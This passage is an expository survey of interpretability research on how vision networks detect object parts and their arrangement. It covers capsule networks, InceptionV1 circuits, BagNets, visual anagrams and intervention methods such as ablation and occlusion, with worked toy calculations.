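The coupling c_ij is the share of part i's output that goes to whole j. The network recomputes it for every image and raises it when the part's prediction points the same way as the whole's current vector. If a nose and a mouth both send all their output to "face" and each predicts a vector of length 1, identical predictions give a sum of length 2 and a face vector of length 4/5. Predictions at right angles give a face vector of length 2/3, and opposite predictions cancel to zero.

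The capsule network made errors on 5.2 per cent of pairs of overlapping handwritten digits, compared with 8.1 per cent for a convolutional network. This accuracy doesn't show that the capsules represent parts. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, tested 121 architectures and found no sign of a hierarchy of parts and wholes. In one network with 16 capsules in each of its first four layers, only about six in the fourth layer were still in use after training. The couplings in the middle layers hardly varied between images. That could happen if each part always belonged to the same whole, but digits share strokes, so one would expect some variation. Stretching or rotating an image also changed the lengths of the capsules' vectors, when it should have changed only their directions.

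*SynDaCaTE* (Levi and van der Wilk, 2025) used artificial images with known parts, such as the lines that make up a character, to locate the problem more precisely. When trained on few images, the capsule network of Sabour and colleagues was less accurate than a convolutional network. The two did about equally well when they received their input from a network already trained to find parts. The capsule network was therefore bad at finding parts in an image, and its method of assembling them gave it no advantage.

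Designed and learned composite detectors are closely related. *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks* (Girshick, Iandola and colleagues, 2014) rewrites the deformable part model exactly as a convolutional network. The part filters become convolutions, and the search for the best placement becomes a kind of max pooling with a learned penalty for distance. A final "object geometry" filter adds the part scores together, using a single 1 at each part's anchor and zeros everywhere else. Girshick and colleagues note that training could set these numbers instead, as it does in an ordinary network.

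### The car detector in InceptionV1

Olah and colleagues describe a car detector in module 4c of InceptionV1. Its weights from window detectors are positive in the upper part of its filter, and those from wheel detectors are positive in the lower part. The detector functions as an object geometry filter, although its anchors were learned in training and not chosen by a designer.

Those weights leave open whether the unit needs both parts or only one. In a simplified version, *wheel* and *window* are the activations of the two earlier detectors in the right places, and

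$$\text{car} = \max(0,\ \text{wheel} + \text{window} - b)$$

| Image | Wheel | Window | Car, b = 0.5 | Car, b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheel only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Window only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both parts | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Very clear wheel only | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

With b = 0.5 the unit computes "or", and each part is a causal referent by itself. With b = 1.5 it computes "and" for ordinary inputs, since adding a wheel changes the activation only if there is a window above it. The last row is an exception, because a wheel that excites its detector twice as much as usual has the same effect as a wheel and a window together.

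No other value of b solves this problem. The unit fires for an ordinary pair only if b is below 2, and then any wheel activation above b makes it fire without a window. Scores in the hierarchy of Fidler and colleagues can't exceed 1, but a ReLU's output has no upper limit. A network could learn to impose one with an extra unit, because max(0, wheel) − max(0, wheel − 1) never rises above 1. The positions of the positive weights don't show whether InceptionV1 does anything similar for cars. Finding out requires the bias, the usual strengths of the inputs and preferably some test images of wheels without cars.

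The next module has no equally pure car detector. The 4c unit's output goes mainly to several units that otherwise seem to detect dogs, which Olah and colleagues regard as a case of superposition. A later detector that includes a car as one of its parts might therefore have its largest weights on units with names like "dog snout", and someone who relied on those names would wrongly conclude that it detects something made of dogs. Because the car is represented as a direction across several units, finding it requires reading their weights together.

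### The dog-head circuit

InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads through two mirrored pathways that span three layers and have negative weights between them. A later unit receives positive input from both pathways and responds to heads facing either way. Head detectors excite the units for a head with a neck only on the side where the head should be. In the final step, where the pathways join, the regions of positive weights for the two orientations extend from the centre in different directions, which lets the snouts meet at the same point.

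The negative weights affect what "either way" means. Let L and R be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head at one place, and let k be the strength of the inhibition. A simple version of the final unit is

$$u = \max(0,\ L - kR) + \max(0,\ R - kL)$$

One clear head gives u = 1 whatever the value of k. With both L and R at 1, u is 2 without inhibition, 1 if k = 0.5, and 0 if k = 1. Depending on k, the same two parts with the same positive weights can therefore detect either "at least one head" or "exactly one head". Olah and colleagues say that the real circuit has "some XOR like properties" (XOR means one or the other but not both). If the inhibition is strong, adding a second head could lower the activation. This would rarely matter in ordinary photographs, because two heads seldom occupy the same place.

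Eyes, fur and snouts also influence the later head detectors through more direct connections that bypass the left and right pathways. If these connections are strong enough, the parts might excite a head detector even when they don't form a head facing in either direction. The two pathways show that the network can compute something more exact than a jumble of parts, but not how much of the final activation depends on that computation.

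### What the parts determine about the whole

A unit's activation is a fixed function of the activations before it. Anyone who knew the weights and biases, and how every earlier unit responded to an image, could calculate how the later unit would respond to it.

A name like "wheel detector" leaves out how strongly the unit fires for a clear wheel and how weakly it fires for a dinner plate. The car example shows that such differences can make the composite detector compute something other than an "and". What the composite detects therefore depends not only on what its parts detect and their weights, but also on the bias and the range of the inputs.

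A mistake about what a part detector responds to carries over into the description of the whole. If the supposed wheel unit really responds to dark discs, the car unit responds to dark discs below windows. But a composite detector can be more selective than any of the detectors that feed it. If the wheel and window detectors each fire by mistake at 10 per cent of places without a car, independently of each other, a unit that requires both will fire by mistake at 1 per cent of these places, and a unit that requires only one will do so at 19 per cent. The assumption of independence is optimistic, since a café with round tables under its windows might set off both detectors.

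On theories that tie content to function, the content of a part detector can also depend on that of the whole. Training changes a part detector's weights according to its effect on later units. If a disc detector was useful mainly because it helped to detect cars, Shea's account could count it as representing wheels. Deformable part models have a similar two-way dependence, because the program chooses the positions of the parts by their effect on the score of the whole. Causal referents are determined in one direction only, from the image through the parts to the whole, so experimenters can test a part without first settling what the whole detects.

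### How many nameable parts emerge

Wheels and dogs' snouts might be unusually clear examples. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) looked for detectors of 105 parts that people had outlined in photographs of 16 kinds of object. They used a version of AlexNet trained further to locate objects, and focused on the 256 units in its last convolutional layer.

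The test was generous because the researchers cropped the photographs to the object, used images from the training set, and let a search program combine units into the best detector for each part. They also fitted a formula that turned each peak of activation into a box around the part. A part counted as emerging if its average precision, which rises as more examples are found and falls with false alarms, exceeded 30 per cent. Of the 105 parts, 34 emerged. Horses' torsos scored 72 and cats' heads 59, but horses' ears scored 7 and people's feet 3. For 71 parts, some combination of units found more than half of the examples, though often with many false alarms.

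Even 34 may be too high for large parts. The filters in the first layer are only 11 pixels wide, yet the best unit there scored 43 for cows' torsos with the fitted boxes and zero without them. In a photograph cropped to a cow, the torso is nearly always in the same place, so a formula can draw a good box around it using little information from the unit.

Conversely, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues then asked how many units respond to any nameable part. For each unit and each kind of object, an annotator looked at the ten images with the strongest activations and said whether the active regions showed the same thing in at least seven. On average, 7 per cent of the units matched a part of the object, 3 per cent matched the background, and 10 per cent matched something else, such as a colour, a piece of a part or several parts together. The rest matched nothing the annotators could identify.

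The picture changes for the units that matter most to the network's answers. The researchers set each unit j to zero and measured the average fall in the score for the correct class over a set I of images:

$$\delta_j = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\left(s_i - s_i^{\,j}\right)$$

Here s_i is the normal score for image i and s_i^j is the score without the unit. Only about 9 of the 256 units made a clear difference for any one class, and 40 per cent of those matched a nameable part. Removing these units together lowered the average score of 69.2 by 48.6, while removing all the others lowered it by 28.8. Studying only the influential units will therefore reveal many more parts than sampling units at random.

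These percentages are based on the ten strongest images for each kind of object, so they show what accompanies strong firing, not what causes it. One unit matched wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that it responds to several things at once, possibly because they share a property that people don't notice. All three are usually at the bottom of the object, where it meets the ground, and the cropping would have put them at the bottom of the picture too. If the unit responded to where objects touch the ground, it would be detecting one feature shared by different kinds of parts.

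The parts for which detectors emerged tended to be large or useful for telling classes apart. If blacking out a part sharply lowered the score, the network usually had good detectors for that part. For bicycles, the wheel was the only such part. A network trained to classify scenes, where the parts of objects matter less, had weaker part detectors than the one trained to locate objects. These results fit the functional theories of content.

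### Parts in transformers and slot models

Much less is known about nameable parts in vision transformers. Levi and van der Wilk show at least that attention is well suited to assembling them. They trained several kinds of network to infer one to three characters from the exact positions and shapes of the characters' lines, given in random order. Networks with two or more layers of attention had less than a tenth of the average squared error of any other kind of network. Networks with a single attention layer did much worse, even with about four times as many parameters. But all these networks received the parts as input, so the result doesn't show whether a transformer trained on photographs learns to detect parts.

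In *Exploring Compositionality in Vision Transformers using Wavelet Representations*, Purushottamdas, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested whether a trained transformer's representation of an image is a combination of its representations of simpler components. They split each photograph into a coarse version and three sets of fine detail (horizontal, vertical and diagonal), and ran each through the network separately. The plain sum of the four resulting representations did not resemble the representation of the original photograph, but a sum with learned weights came much closer. Each component covers the whole picture, unlike a part such as a wheel or a snout. The coarse version also looks much like the original, so a sum that relied mostly on it might come close with little contribution from the other three.

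Other researchers still try to design the hierarchy. In a capsule network, a lip and an ear both contribute to one vector for the face. *Modern GLOM* (2026) instead proposes giving each part its own copy of the face vector. Comparing the two copies shows whether the lip and the ear belong to the same face.

Slot attention divides the patches of an image among a small set of vectors called slots, so that each slot summarises one region. *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies* (Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues, 2026) arranges slots in two levels on top of DINOv2, whose weights are left unchanged. One version finds objects and then divides them into parts, while the other finds parts and then groups them into objects. Both were trained only to reconstruct DINOv2's activations.

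The two versions found 2.2 and 1.7 per cent of the parts that people had outlined. When a version found both a part and the object it belonged to, it linked them correctly in 96 to 98 per cent of cases, but it found both for less than 1 per cent of all the parts, so the high accuracy may apply only to unusually easy examples. The low coverage shows that slots trained in this way seldom follow the outlines people draw, but it doesn't show that DINOv2 lacks information about parts.

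The part slots were still useful. A language model given part slots from the objects-first version answered 48.6 per cent of questions about images correctly, compared with 47.5 per cent when given seven ordinary slots. Much of the gain came from having more slots, since the model scored 48.1 per cent with 35 ordinary ones. DINOv2's undivided patches did better than any of these sets of slots, at 49.3 per cent.

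Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues trace the mismatch partly to the training goal. A chair can be treated as one object, as a back, seat and legs, or as many small surfaces, and training for accurate reconstruction doesn't favour any of these divisions. Class labels favour some divisions over others, which may be why AlexNet had good detectors for bicycle wheels but not for horses' ears.

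## Whether the arrangement of parts matters

A car detector that takes input from wheel and window detectors might respond to wheels and windows anywhere in a picture, or only to wheels below windows. Such a detector could respond to any of three grades of whole. The loosest is a *set of parts* in any order. In a *local arrangement*, each part has the right neighbours. In a *global configuration*, each part is in the right place relative to all the others, however far apart they are. Scrambling a face or a car would affect detectors of the three grades differently:

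| Test image | Set of parts | Local arrangement | Global configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary face or car | high | high | high |
| Face with its upper and lower halves swapped, or car with its front and rear halves swapped | high | high | low |
| Face or car with every part moved separately | high | low | low |

Swapping the left and right halves of a car image puts the bumpers in the middle but leaves each wheel below a window, so some of the local arrangement survives. The dog-head circuit in InceptionV1 seems to need at least a local arrangement, since its response depends on which side of the head the neck is on.

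Whether something counts as a part or an arrangement of parts depends on scale. An eye is one part of a face, but it is also an arrangement of a pupil, an iris and two lids. Cutting a picture into small pieces destroys parts like the eye as well as their arrangement, so a drop in activation doesn't show which of the two the detector needed. For faces, *The many faces of configural processing* (Maurer, Le Grand and Mondloch, 2002) also distinguishes the basic layout (eyes above nose above mouth) from the exact distances between the features. Scrambling a face disturbs both the layout and the distances.

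### Classifying images from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, built networks that can't use arrangement beyond a small patch. Their BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 in which many filters 3 pixels wide become filters 1 pixel wide. This keeps the receptive fields in the last convolutional layer to 9, 17 or 33 pixels. The network turns each patch x_p into a list of 2,048 numbers, φ(x_p), and a weighted sum of these gives the patch's evidence for class c. The score for the class is the average over all P patches:

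$$\text{score}_c = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} w_c \cdot \phi(x_p)$$

If a model averages the evidence from patches of an image, the position of each patch doesn't matter, because an average doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Brendel and Bethge point out that five loose wheels would therefore give such a model more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle. If each wheel contributes 4, a frame 3 and a saddle 2, a bicycle totals 13 and five wheels total 20.

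BagNets are nevertheless fairly accurate. With patches 17 pixels wide, the correct class was among the network's five best guesses for 80.5 per cent of ImageNet photographs, about the same as for AlexNet. With patches 33 pixels wide, the figure was 87.6 per cent. The first guess was correct 41, 55 and 61 per cent of the time for the three patch sizes. Some of the evidence the networks used had little to do with the object. They often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people hold tench up like trophies for photographs.

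This accuracy shows how much of ImageNet a network could classify without using the arrangement of parts, but ordinary networks might still use arrangement. Brendel and Bethge tested VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, on images scrambled by a texture-synthesis program, which makes a new image with the same statistics of hidden activations as the original but a different layout. Accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent, although people found many of the scrambled images hard to recognise. The scrambled images can preserve local arrangements, because the matched statistics include activations of units with sizeable receptive fields. The test is therefore evidence against VGG-16 relying on global arrangement, but it doesn't show that the network detects only sets of parts. The program also doesn't work for ResNets or DenseNets, two deeper families of network.

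A second test looked for interactions between distant parts of an image. Let s(x) be the score for a class and δ_i the change that replaces patch i with its average colour. For a BagNet, if the altered patches are far enough apart,

$$s(x) - s\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big[s(x) - s(x + \delta_i)\big]$$

If a network scores each patch of an image independently, removing several patches together lowers the score by the sum of the falls from removing each one alone. The researchers removed about a quarter of each image and measured the correlation between the actual fall and this sum. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed more.

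A correlation can miss some interactions between parts. Suppose a unit's activation falls from 0.5 to 0 if either a wheel or a window is removed. The separate falls add up to 1, but removing both parts lowers the activation by only 0.5. If the joint fall were half the sum in every image, the two would still be perfectly correlated. A score can also depend on position without any interactions, for instance by adding 1 for an eye in the upper half of the picture and subtracting 1 for an eye in the lower half.

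### Scrambling parts inside the network

Shuffling pieces of a picture breaks up parts and creates artificial edges. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, avoided this by shuffling activations instead. They first trained base networks with receptive fields of 11, 23, 47, 95 or 227 pixels, then froze the weights. A second network learned to combine a base network's activations from neighbouring positions. In one version, they shuffled the positions of the activations in the same way for every image. All the detected parts were still available, but parts that belonged together were no longer next to each other.

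The researchers used three collections of images: ImageNet, colour photographs of 50 kinds of animal, and 75,471 drawings of 125 kinds of object. Adding the second network greatly improved accuracy on the drawings when the base network had a small receptive field, but improved it much less on the two collections of photographs. With shuffled input, the benefit shrank for the drawings and disappeared for the photographs. A second network with filters one pixel wide, which added depth but couldn't combine information from different positions, helped only slightly. The second network had therefore learned to use the arrangement of parts.

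Shuffling only at test time, after training on the normal arrangement, gave a similar result. Accuracy fell sharply on drawings, less on ImageNet and least on the animal photographs. Shuffling only neighbouring positions reduced accuracy much less, so disturbed input alone does not explain the drop.

The effect also varied between ImageNet classes. Farahat and colleagues divided each class's score after shuffling by its score before, and with the smallest receptive field this ratio ranged from 0.05 to 0.91. The least affected classes included zebras, brain coral and fields of rapeseed, which have distinctive textures, while the most affected included water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts. A network may therefore contain detectors of all three grades, and an average over classes would hide the difference.

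Even for drawings, accuracy improved little once the base network's receptive field was more than 47 pixels wide (4 to 5 per cent of the image's area). Farahat and colleagues concluded that these networks use arrangement to build features of intermediate size, and found no evidence that the networks use an object's global shape. The researchers suggest that very small features occur in too many classes, while very large ones are missing from too many examples of a class.

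The researchers also cropped pictures repeatedly to find the smallest piece that a network could still classify. The network with the largest receptive field could classify the smallest pieces, such as a zebra's face or some of its stripes. A small piece can therefore be enough for the network, but it may still use the rest of the animal when it is visible.

These results conflict less with the BagNet results than they seem to, because a patch 33 pixels wide can contain a small eye and part of a snout, and a BagNet can use their arrangement within the patch. Both studies suggest that the convolutional networks they tested rely mainly on patterns a few dozen pixels wide. Whether a researcher says these networks use the arrangement of parts therefore depends on whether they count such a pattern as one part or several.

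### Silhouettes with the wrong lower half

Psychologists call shape that depends on how distant parts fit together *configural shape*. Nicholas Baker and colleagues' *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (2023) describes two tests from a 2018 study, *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. Both tests used silhouettes that networks had classified correctly. One scrambled the parts but preserved many of the local edges, and the other preserved the global shape. The 2018 study concluded that networks encode short pieces of outline and their local relations, but apparently not how the pieces form a whole.

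Baker and James Elder followed this in 2022 with a study using silhouettes of nine kinds of animal. They cut each silhouette along its horizontal midline, flipped the lower half from left to right and rejoined the halves. A bear's legs might then point in the opposite direction from its head, although nearly all of its outline was locally unchanged. The data that Baker (2022) published for *Deep Learning Models Fail to Capture the Holistic Nature of Human Shape Perception* label these rejoined animals "Frankenstein" and the other two conditions "whole" and "fragmented". The Frankenstein silhouettes were harder for people to recognize, but not for the convolutional networks. Elder concluded that such networks don't use configural shape as people do, according to YFile, the news site of York University in Canada.

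*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* argues that flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing, and that black silhouettes can hide subtle differences. Another possible explanation for the result is that the network recognises a bear from its head alone. It would then give the same answer whichever way the legs point, even if its bear-head detector depends strictly on the arrangement of ears and muzzle.

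### Visual anagrams

In the same paper, Doshi, Fel, Konkle and Alvarez (2025) introduced a test that uses pairs of pictures made from identical pieces. Sixteen square pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. An image generator creates each pair by starting from noise and improving the picture in steps. At each step it combines two corrections, one for the first animal in the first order and one for the second animal in the second order. The original test has 72 pairs showing nine kinds of animal.

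A network succeeds on a pair only if it classifies both pictures correctly. With f for the network's answer, y for the correct one and N for the number of pairs, the *configural shape score* is

$$\text{CSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i^{(1)}) = y_i^{(1)} \text{ and } f(x_i^{(2)}) = y_i^{(2)}\right]$$

Random guessing among nine animals would score 1/81, or about 1.2 per cent. A network that ignored arrangement completely would give both pictures the same answer and score zero.

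The researchers tested 86 trained networks. Four of them illustrate the range:

| Network | Training | First guess correct on ImageNet | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | Class labels | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | Class labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels (self-supervised) | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with captions (language-aligned) | 75.0% | 77.8% |

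The two ViT-B/16 networks are about equally accurate on ImageNet, but the one trained with captions recognised more than three times as many pairs. A ResNet-50 scored 16.7 per cent. The best networks approached the score of people who saw each picture for three quarters of a second. A larger test of 1,440 pairs gave almost the same ranking (correlation 0.99). Training on stylised pictures, which makes networks prefer shape to texture, had little or no effect on the score.

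The paper attributes the high scores mainly to training that compares small views with large ones. DINOv2 is trained to match its output for a small crop of a picture to another network's output for the whole picture. Captions may have a similar effect by linking a picture's details to a description of the whole picture. But DINOv2 and SigLIP also learned from far more images than ImageNet contains, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the type of training.

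The way a transformer represents position matters too. The standard ViT-B/16 adds a learned vector for each absolute position. Rotary position embedding instead rotates the query q and the key k by angles that depend on their positions m and n. With R_m for the rotation at position m,

$$(R_m q)\cdot(R_n k) = q \cdot (R_{n-m}\, k)$$

The result depends only on the displacement between the two patches. Among transformers trained on class labels, changing the position code raised the score from 23.6 to 51.4 per cent. *When Models See Wholes*, a conference abstract by Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026), states that supervised vision transformers fail the test. That seems too broad, because a different position code closes much of the gap.

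Results from BagNets suggest that networks don't recognise the animals from new patterns where two pieces meet. BagNet patches cross these seams, but even the best BagNet recognised only 4 of the 72 pairs. However, the pieces are 64 pixels wide, almost twice the width of the largest BagNet patch, so a network might still succeed by recognising a few neighbouring pieces that form a head. Success on the test therefore shows that a network uses the arrangement of parts over more than about 33 pixels, but doesn't fully establish that it uses the arrangement of the whole image.

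A network that is sensitive to how an animal's parts are arranged may not be sensitive to how objects are arranged in a scene. *Stranger Things* (November 2026) examined pairs of objects that usually have a fixed arrangement, such as a rider above a horse. Using a linear probe on DINOv3, it found no measurable link between how fixed a pair's usual arrangement is and how well the probe recognised one of the objects. The correlation between variation in arrangement and recognition was slightly negative on the final set of images (−0.09) and slightly positive on an earlier set (0.10). The paper notes that a direct test would compare the same pair in its usual arrangement and in an unusual one.

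### Outputs and intermediate detectors

A network's answer can be independent of how parts are arranged even if the responses of its intermediate detectors are not. The last step of a BagNet discards the positions of patches, but a unit before that step may respond only to an eye above a snout within its patch. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are a clearer example of sensitivity to arrangement, since they respond more strongly to short lines along an arc than to the same lines in a straight row. Conversely, a network that solves anagrams must use arrangement somewhere, but many of its units may still detect sets of parts regardless of their arrangement.

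Some studies have therefore looked at the layers in between. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Configural-Shape Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how similar a layer's activations for a picture were to those for altered versions. Their index subtracts the similarity after scrambling from the average similarity after shifting, rotating or resizing. Scores were modest across 92 networks (a ResNet-50 scored 0.24 out of a maximum of 1) and tended to rise with depth. But a layer that is very sensitive to scrambling can still score low if its activations also change when the picture is rotated.

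The anagram study compared three kinds of picture pairs: the same pieces showing different animals, different pieces showing the same animal, and different pieces showing different animals. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, a language-aligned transformer, pictures made from the same pieces were the most similar. Just past the middle of the network, pictures of the same animal began to resemble each other more, and by the end, sharing pieces no longer mattered. In a ResNet-50, shared pieces mattered more than shared animals in every layer.

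To test where this change happens in DINOv2, researchers stopped each patch from attending to patches more than one or two steps away, one layer at a time. This lowered the configural shape score, most of all in the middle layers. Blocking attention to the nearby patches instead had little effect. A step is only 14 pixels, so "long-range" attention in this experiment can begin within a single puzzle piece. The result shows that the network needs attention beyond close neighbours, but it may not need attention across the whole animal.

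A follow-up from January 2026, *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers*, asked what the middle layers preserve. For each layer, it splits the vector of patch p in image x into three terms:

$$f_p(x) = \mu + \mu_p + c_p(x)$$

Here μ is the average over all patches and images, μ_p is the average additional effect of being at position p, and c_p(x) is the remainder, which the paper calls content. In DINOv2, the position terms kept the two-dimensional layout of the patches through all 12 layers. In a transformer trained on class labels, they collapsed almost to a line by layer 5. Content also changed more between early and late layers in DINOv2 than in the other network. The paper suggests that in DINOv2 an "eye" becomes an eye within a face, while the other network only refines the eye. This is a plausible explanation of the difference in scores, but the paper compared only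 two networks and didn't test what happens when the layout of the position terms is destroyed.

Networks trained on labels do have some information about shape. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (July 2026) trained linear probes to separate objects from their backgrounds. Most of the probes still worked well when the researchers replaced the textures at random, whether the transformer had learned from labels, from images alone or from captions. A low anagram score could therefore mean that a network has this information but doesn't use it for classification. But separating an object from its background may require only local pieces of outline.

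The results so far concern whole layers, and a layer can respond to arrangement without any particular unit doing so. *I Walk the Line* (April 2026) tested individual attention heads in vision transformers. It compared images in which a curve continues from one patch into the next with versions in which a rotation breaks the curve but leaves the pixels of the target patch unchanged. Each head was scored by the ratio of the attention that neighbouring patches paid to the target when the curve continued to the attention they paid when it was broken. Heads with high ratios were mostly in the first four layers. The target patch's own content can't explain the difference, because it is the same in both cases, so these heads respond to a local arrangement. A comparable test for 4b:409 would keep a dog's eyes, snout and fur intact and change only their positions.

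## Interventions on images, units and weights

Intervening on an image, for instance by moving a dog's eyes, snout and fur to new positions, can show what makes a unit fire. An experimenter can also intervene on the network, for instance by setting unit 4b:409 to zero while the network classifies an unedited photograph of a dog, which can show how the unit's firing affects later layers. Neither result implies the other, though people often take either one as proof that the unit "detects dog heads".

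### What makes a detector fire and what its firing does

A small causal graph shows why. A detector D receives input from snouts and fur and passes its activation on to the score for "husky". Snouts can also affect the score through other units:

$$\text{snout},\ \text{fur} \rightarrow D \rightarrow \text{score}, \qquad \text{snout} \rightarrow \text{other units} \rightarrow \text{score}$$

Let s and f be 1 if the picture contains a snout or fur and 0 if it doesn't, a the activation of D, and y the score. The strength of each arrow is a number:

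$$a = \alpha s + \beta f, \qquad y = \gamma a + \delta s$$

For a picture that contains both a snout and fur, three made-up networks give these results:

| Network | Fall in a without the snout | Fall in a without the fur | Fall in y with D set to zero | Fall in y without the snout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (α = 1, β = 0, γ = 0, δ = 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B (α = 1, β = 0, γ = 1, δ = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
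| C (α = 0, β = 1, γ = 1, δ = 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In networks A and B, the snout is the causal referent of the detector D, but of these two, only B uses D. Ablating D gives the same result in B and C, although fur drives D in C. Removing the snout lowers the score by 1 in all three networks, so a change in the network's answer doesn't show that D contributed to it. A causal referent depends only on α and β. In functional theories such as Shea's, content also depends on γ, because these theories tie content to what the activation does for the network.

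### Covering, inserting and redrawing parts of an image

The simplest edit is to cover part of a picture and measure how far the activation falls. However, the cover adds something new to the picture. A black square has sharp edges that can excite edge detectors, and Hesse and colleagues point out that black pixels can carry meaning in natural images. The effect of covering a region is also hard to predict by eye, as the crowdworkers in the occlusion experiment found.

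Blurring a region removes detail with fewer artificial edges. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, used blurring on a convolutional network that sorts aircraft photographs into 70 families with 92.2 per cent accuracy. Sharma trained an SAE on the network's last stage, a grid of 7 × 7 positions, and hand-picked eight directions whose strongest patches showed features such as landing gear, cabin windows and biplane struts. Blurring the single most active position lowered a direction's activation by 0.310 on average. Blurring the 3 × 3 block around it lowered the activation by 1.578, compared with 0.286 for a random block elsewhere in the photograph. Much of what drives these directions therefore lies around the position where they are most active. The random block controls well for the blur itself, but it may contain only sky, so blurring a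 different part of the aircraft would be a stricter comparison.

Attention in a vision transformer can make a direction active at one patch because of content in a distant patch. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, studied this in SAE directions from CLIP's image network. Their method, Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE), traces a direction's activation at one patch back through the layers and divides the credit among the patches of the input image. They call the resulting map an effective receptive field. Luo and colleagues used that term for a general property of a unit, but a CaFE map describes one activation in one image.

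One direction, which the researchers named "despair", was most active on a patch of background floor. The map highlighted spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the direction fired only when pills and a frowning face appeared together. A "roaring face" direction fired only when an open mouth appeared with eyes and a nose.

These maps only estimate causes, so the researchers tested them by insertion. They started with a blank image, added patches of the original in order of estimated importance, and measured how quickly the activation recovered. Across the layers, patches ranked by CaFE restored the activation faster than patches ranked by the direction's own activation. CaFE had a modest advantage even for directions that activate in the same place as their cause. The researchers compared four methods of dividing the credit, and AttnLRP, which was designed for transformers, worked best.

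Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 directions in each layer by hand. Directions whose active patch was in a different place from the cause of the activation were rare before layer 9 but made up about 14 per cent of those in layer 22. The active patch is therefore a reasonable place to look for the cause for most directions, but its location alone isn't enough to identify the exceptions.

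Adding and removing patches can give different answers about which parts matter. Suppose one unit fires only for eyes and a mouth together, and another fires for either:

| Unit | Eyes added to a blank image | Eyes removed from a whole face |
|---|---|---|
| Fires for eyes and mouth together | stays at 0 | falls from 1 to 0 |
| Fires for eyes or mouth | rises from 0 to 1 | stays at 1 |

Only inserting single patches would wrongly suggest that eyes don't matter to the "and" unit, and only removing them would wrongly suggest the same about the "or" unit. Han and colleagues partly avoid this problem by adding patches cumulatively, so that the activation jumps when the last necessary patch is added. But both methods show which regions matter, not which properties of those regions, because a patch with an eye in it also contains fur and a particular colour.

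Image generators can change one property within a region. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses them both to find a name for a unit and to test it. A language model proposes a label, a generator draws five pictures of it with varied angles and lighting, and the language model uses the unit's average activation to propose the next label. This repeats for ten rounds. One unit that might at first have been labelled "pool table" responded more strongly to weightlifting. Pictures of the final label activated a unit more than control pictures did about 95 per cent of the time, averaged over six combinations of network and training data. But the average correlation between a unit's activation and how well an image matched its label was below 0.1 in all six. This must be partly because most images contain nothing the label describes. The low correlation also fits the evidence from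 ResNet-50 that names based on strong activation explain little about weak activation.

A generated picture of weightlifting usually contains a gym and a person as well, so it doesn't isolate one cause of the activation. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore add a test in which a second generator removes the labelled object from a picture, and they measure how far the activation falls. Removal is easier to interpret than replacement because, as Hesse and colleagues note, replacing a feature also deletes the original. If a generator turns a setter's snout into a spaniel's and the activation falls, the cause could be the loss of the setter's snout or the presence of the spaniel's.

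Image generators can also fail to make the requested change, or make unrequested ones. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) marks the region that should change, then requires enough change inside it and very little outside. *CPathOGen* (2026) generates images of stained tissue and uses one to probe a model only if the requested change can be recovered from the image.

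According to *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), people can hardly distinguish the best generated images from real ones. A network might still distinguish them, because networks respond to patterns that people can't see, and a generator could leave such a pattern in every picture it edits. One could measure this by having the generator redraw the region without changing its content and checking whether the activation changes.

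Rendered scenes offer the most control, because a program can turn a dog's head by one degree while keeping the lighting, fur and background fixed. An effect found this way may not be common in photographs if the rendered images don't resemble them closely.

### Overlap and ablation of single units

Network dissection, the method that produced the names "airplane" and "bus", measures how closely a unit's active regions match a concept's regions, without intervening on anything. The score is the area where the two sets of regions overlap divided by their combined area. A unit counts as active only at the 1 per cent of positions where its activation is highest.

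In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied this to a VGG-16 network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They compared the 512 units in its last convolutional layer with 1,825 concepts and found matches for 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

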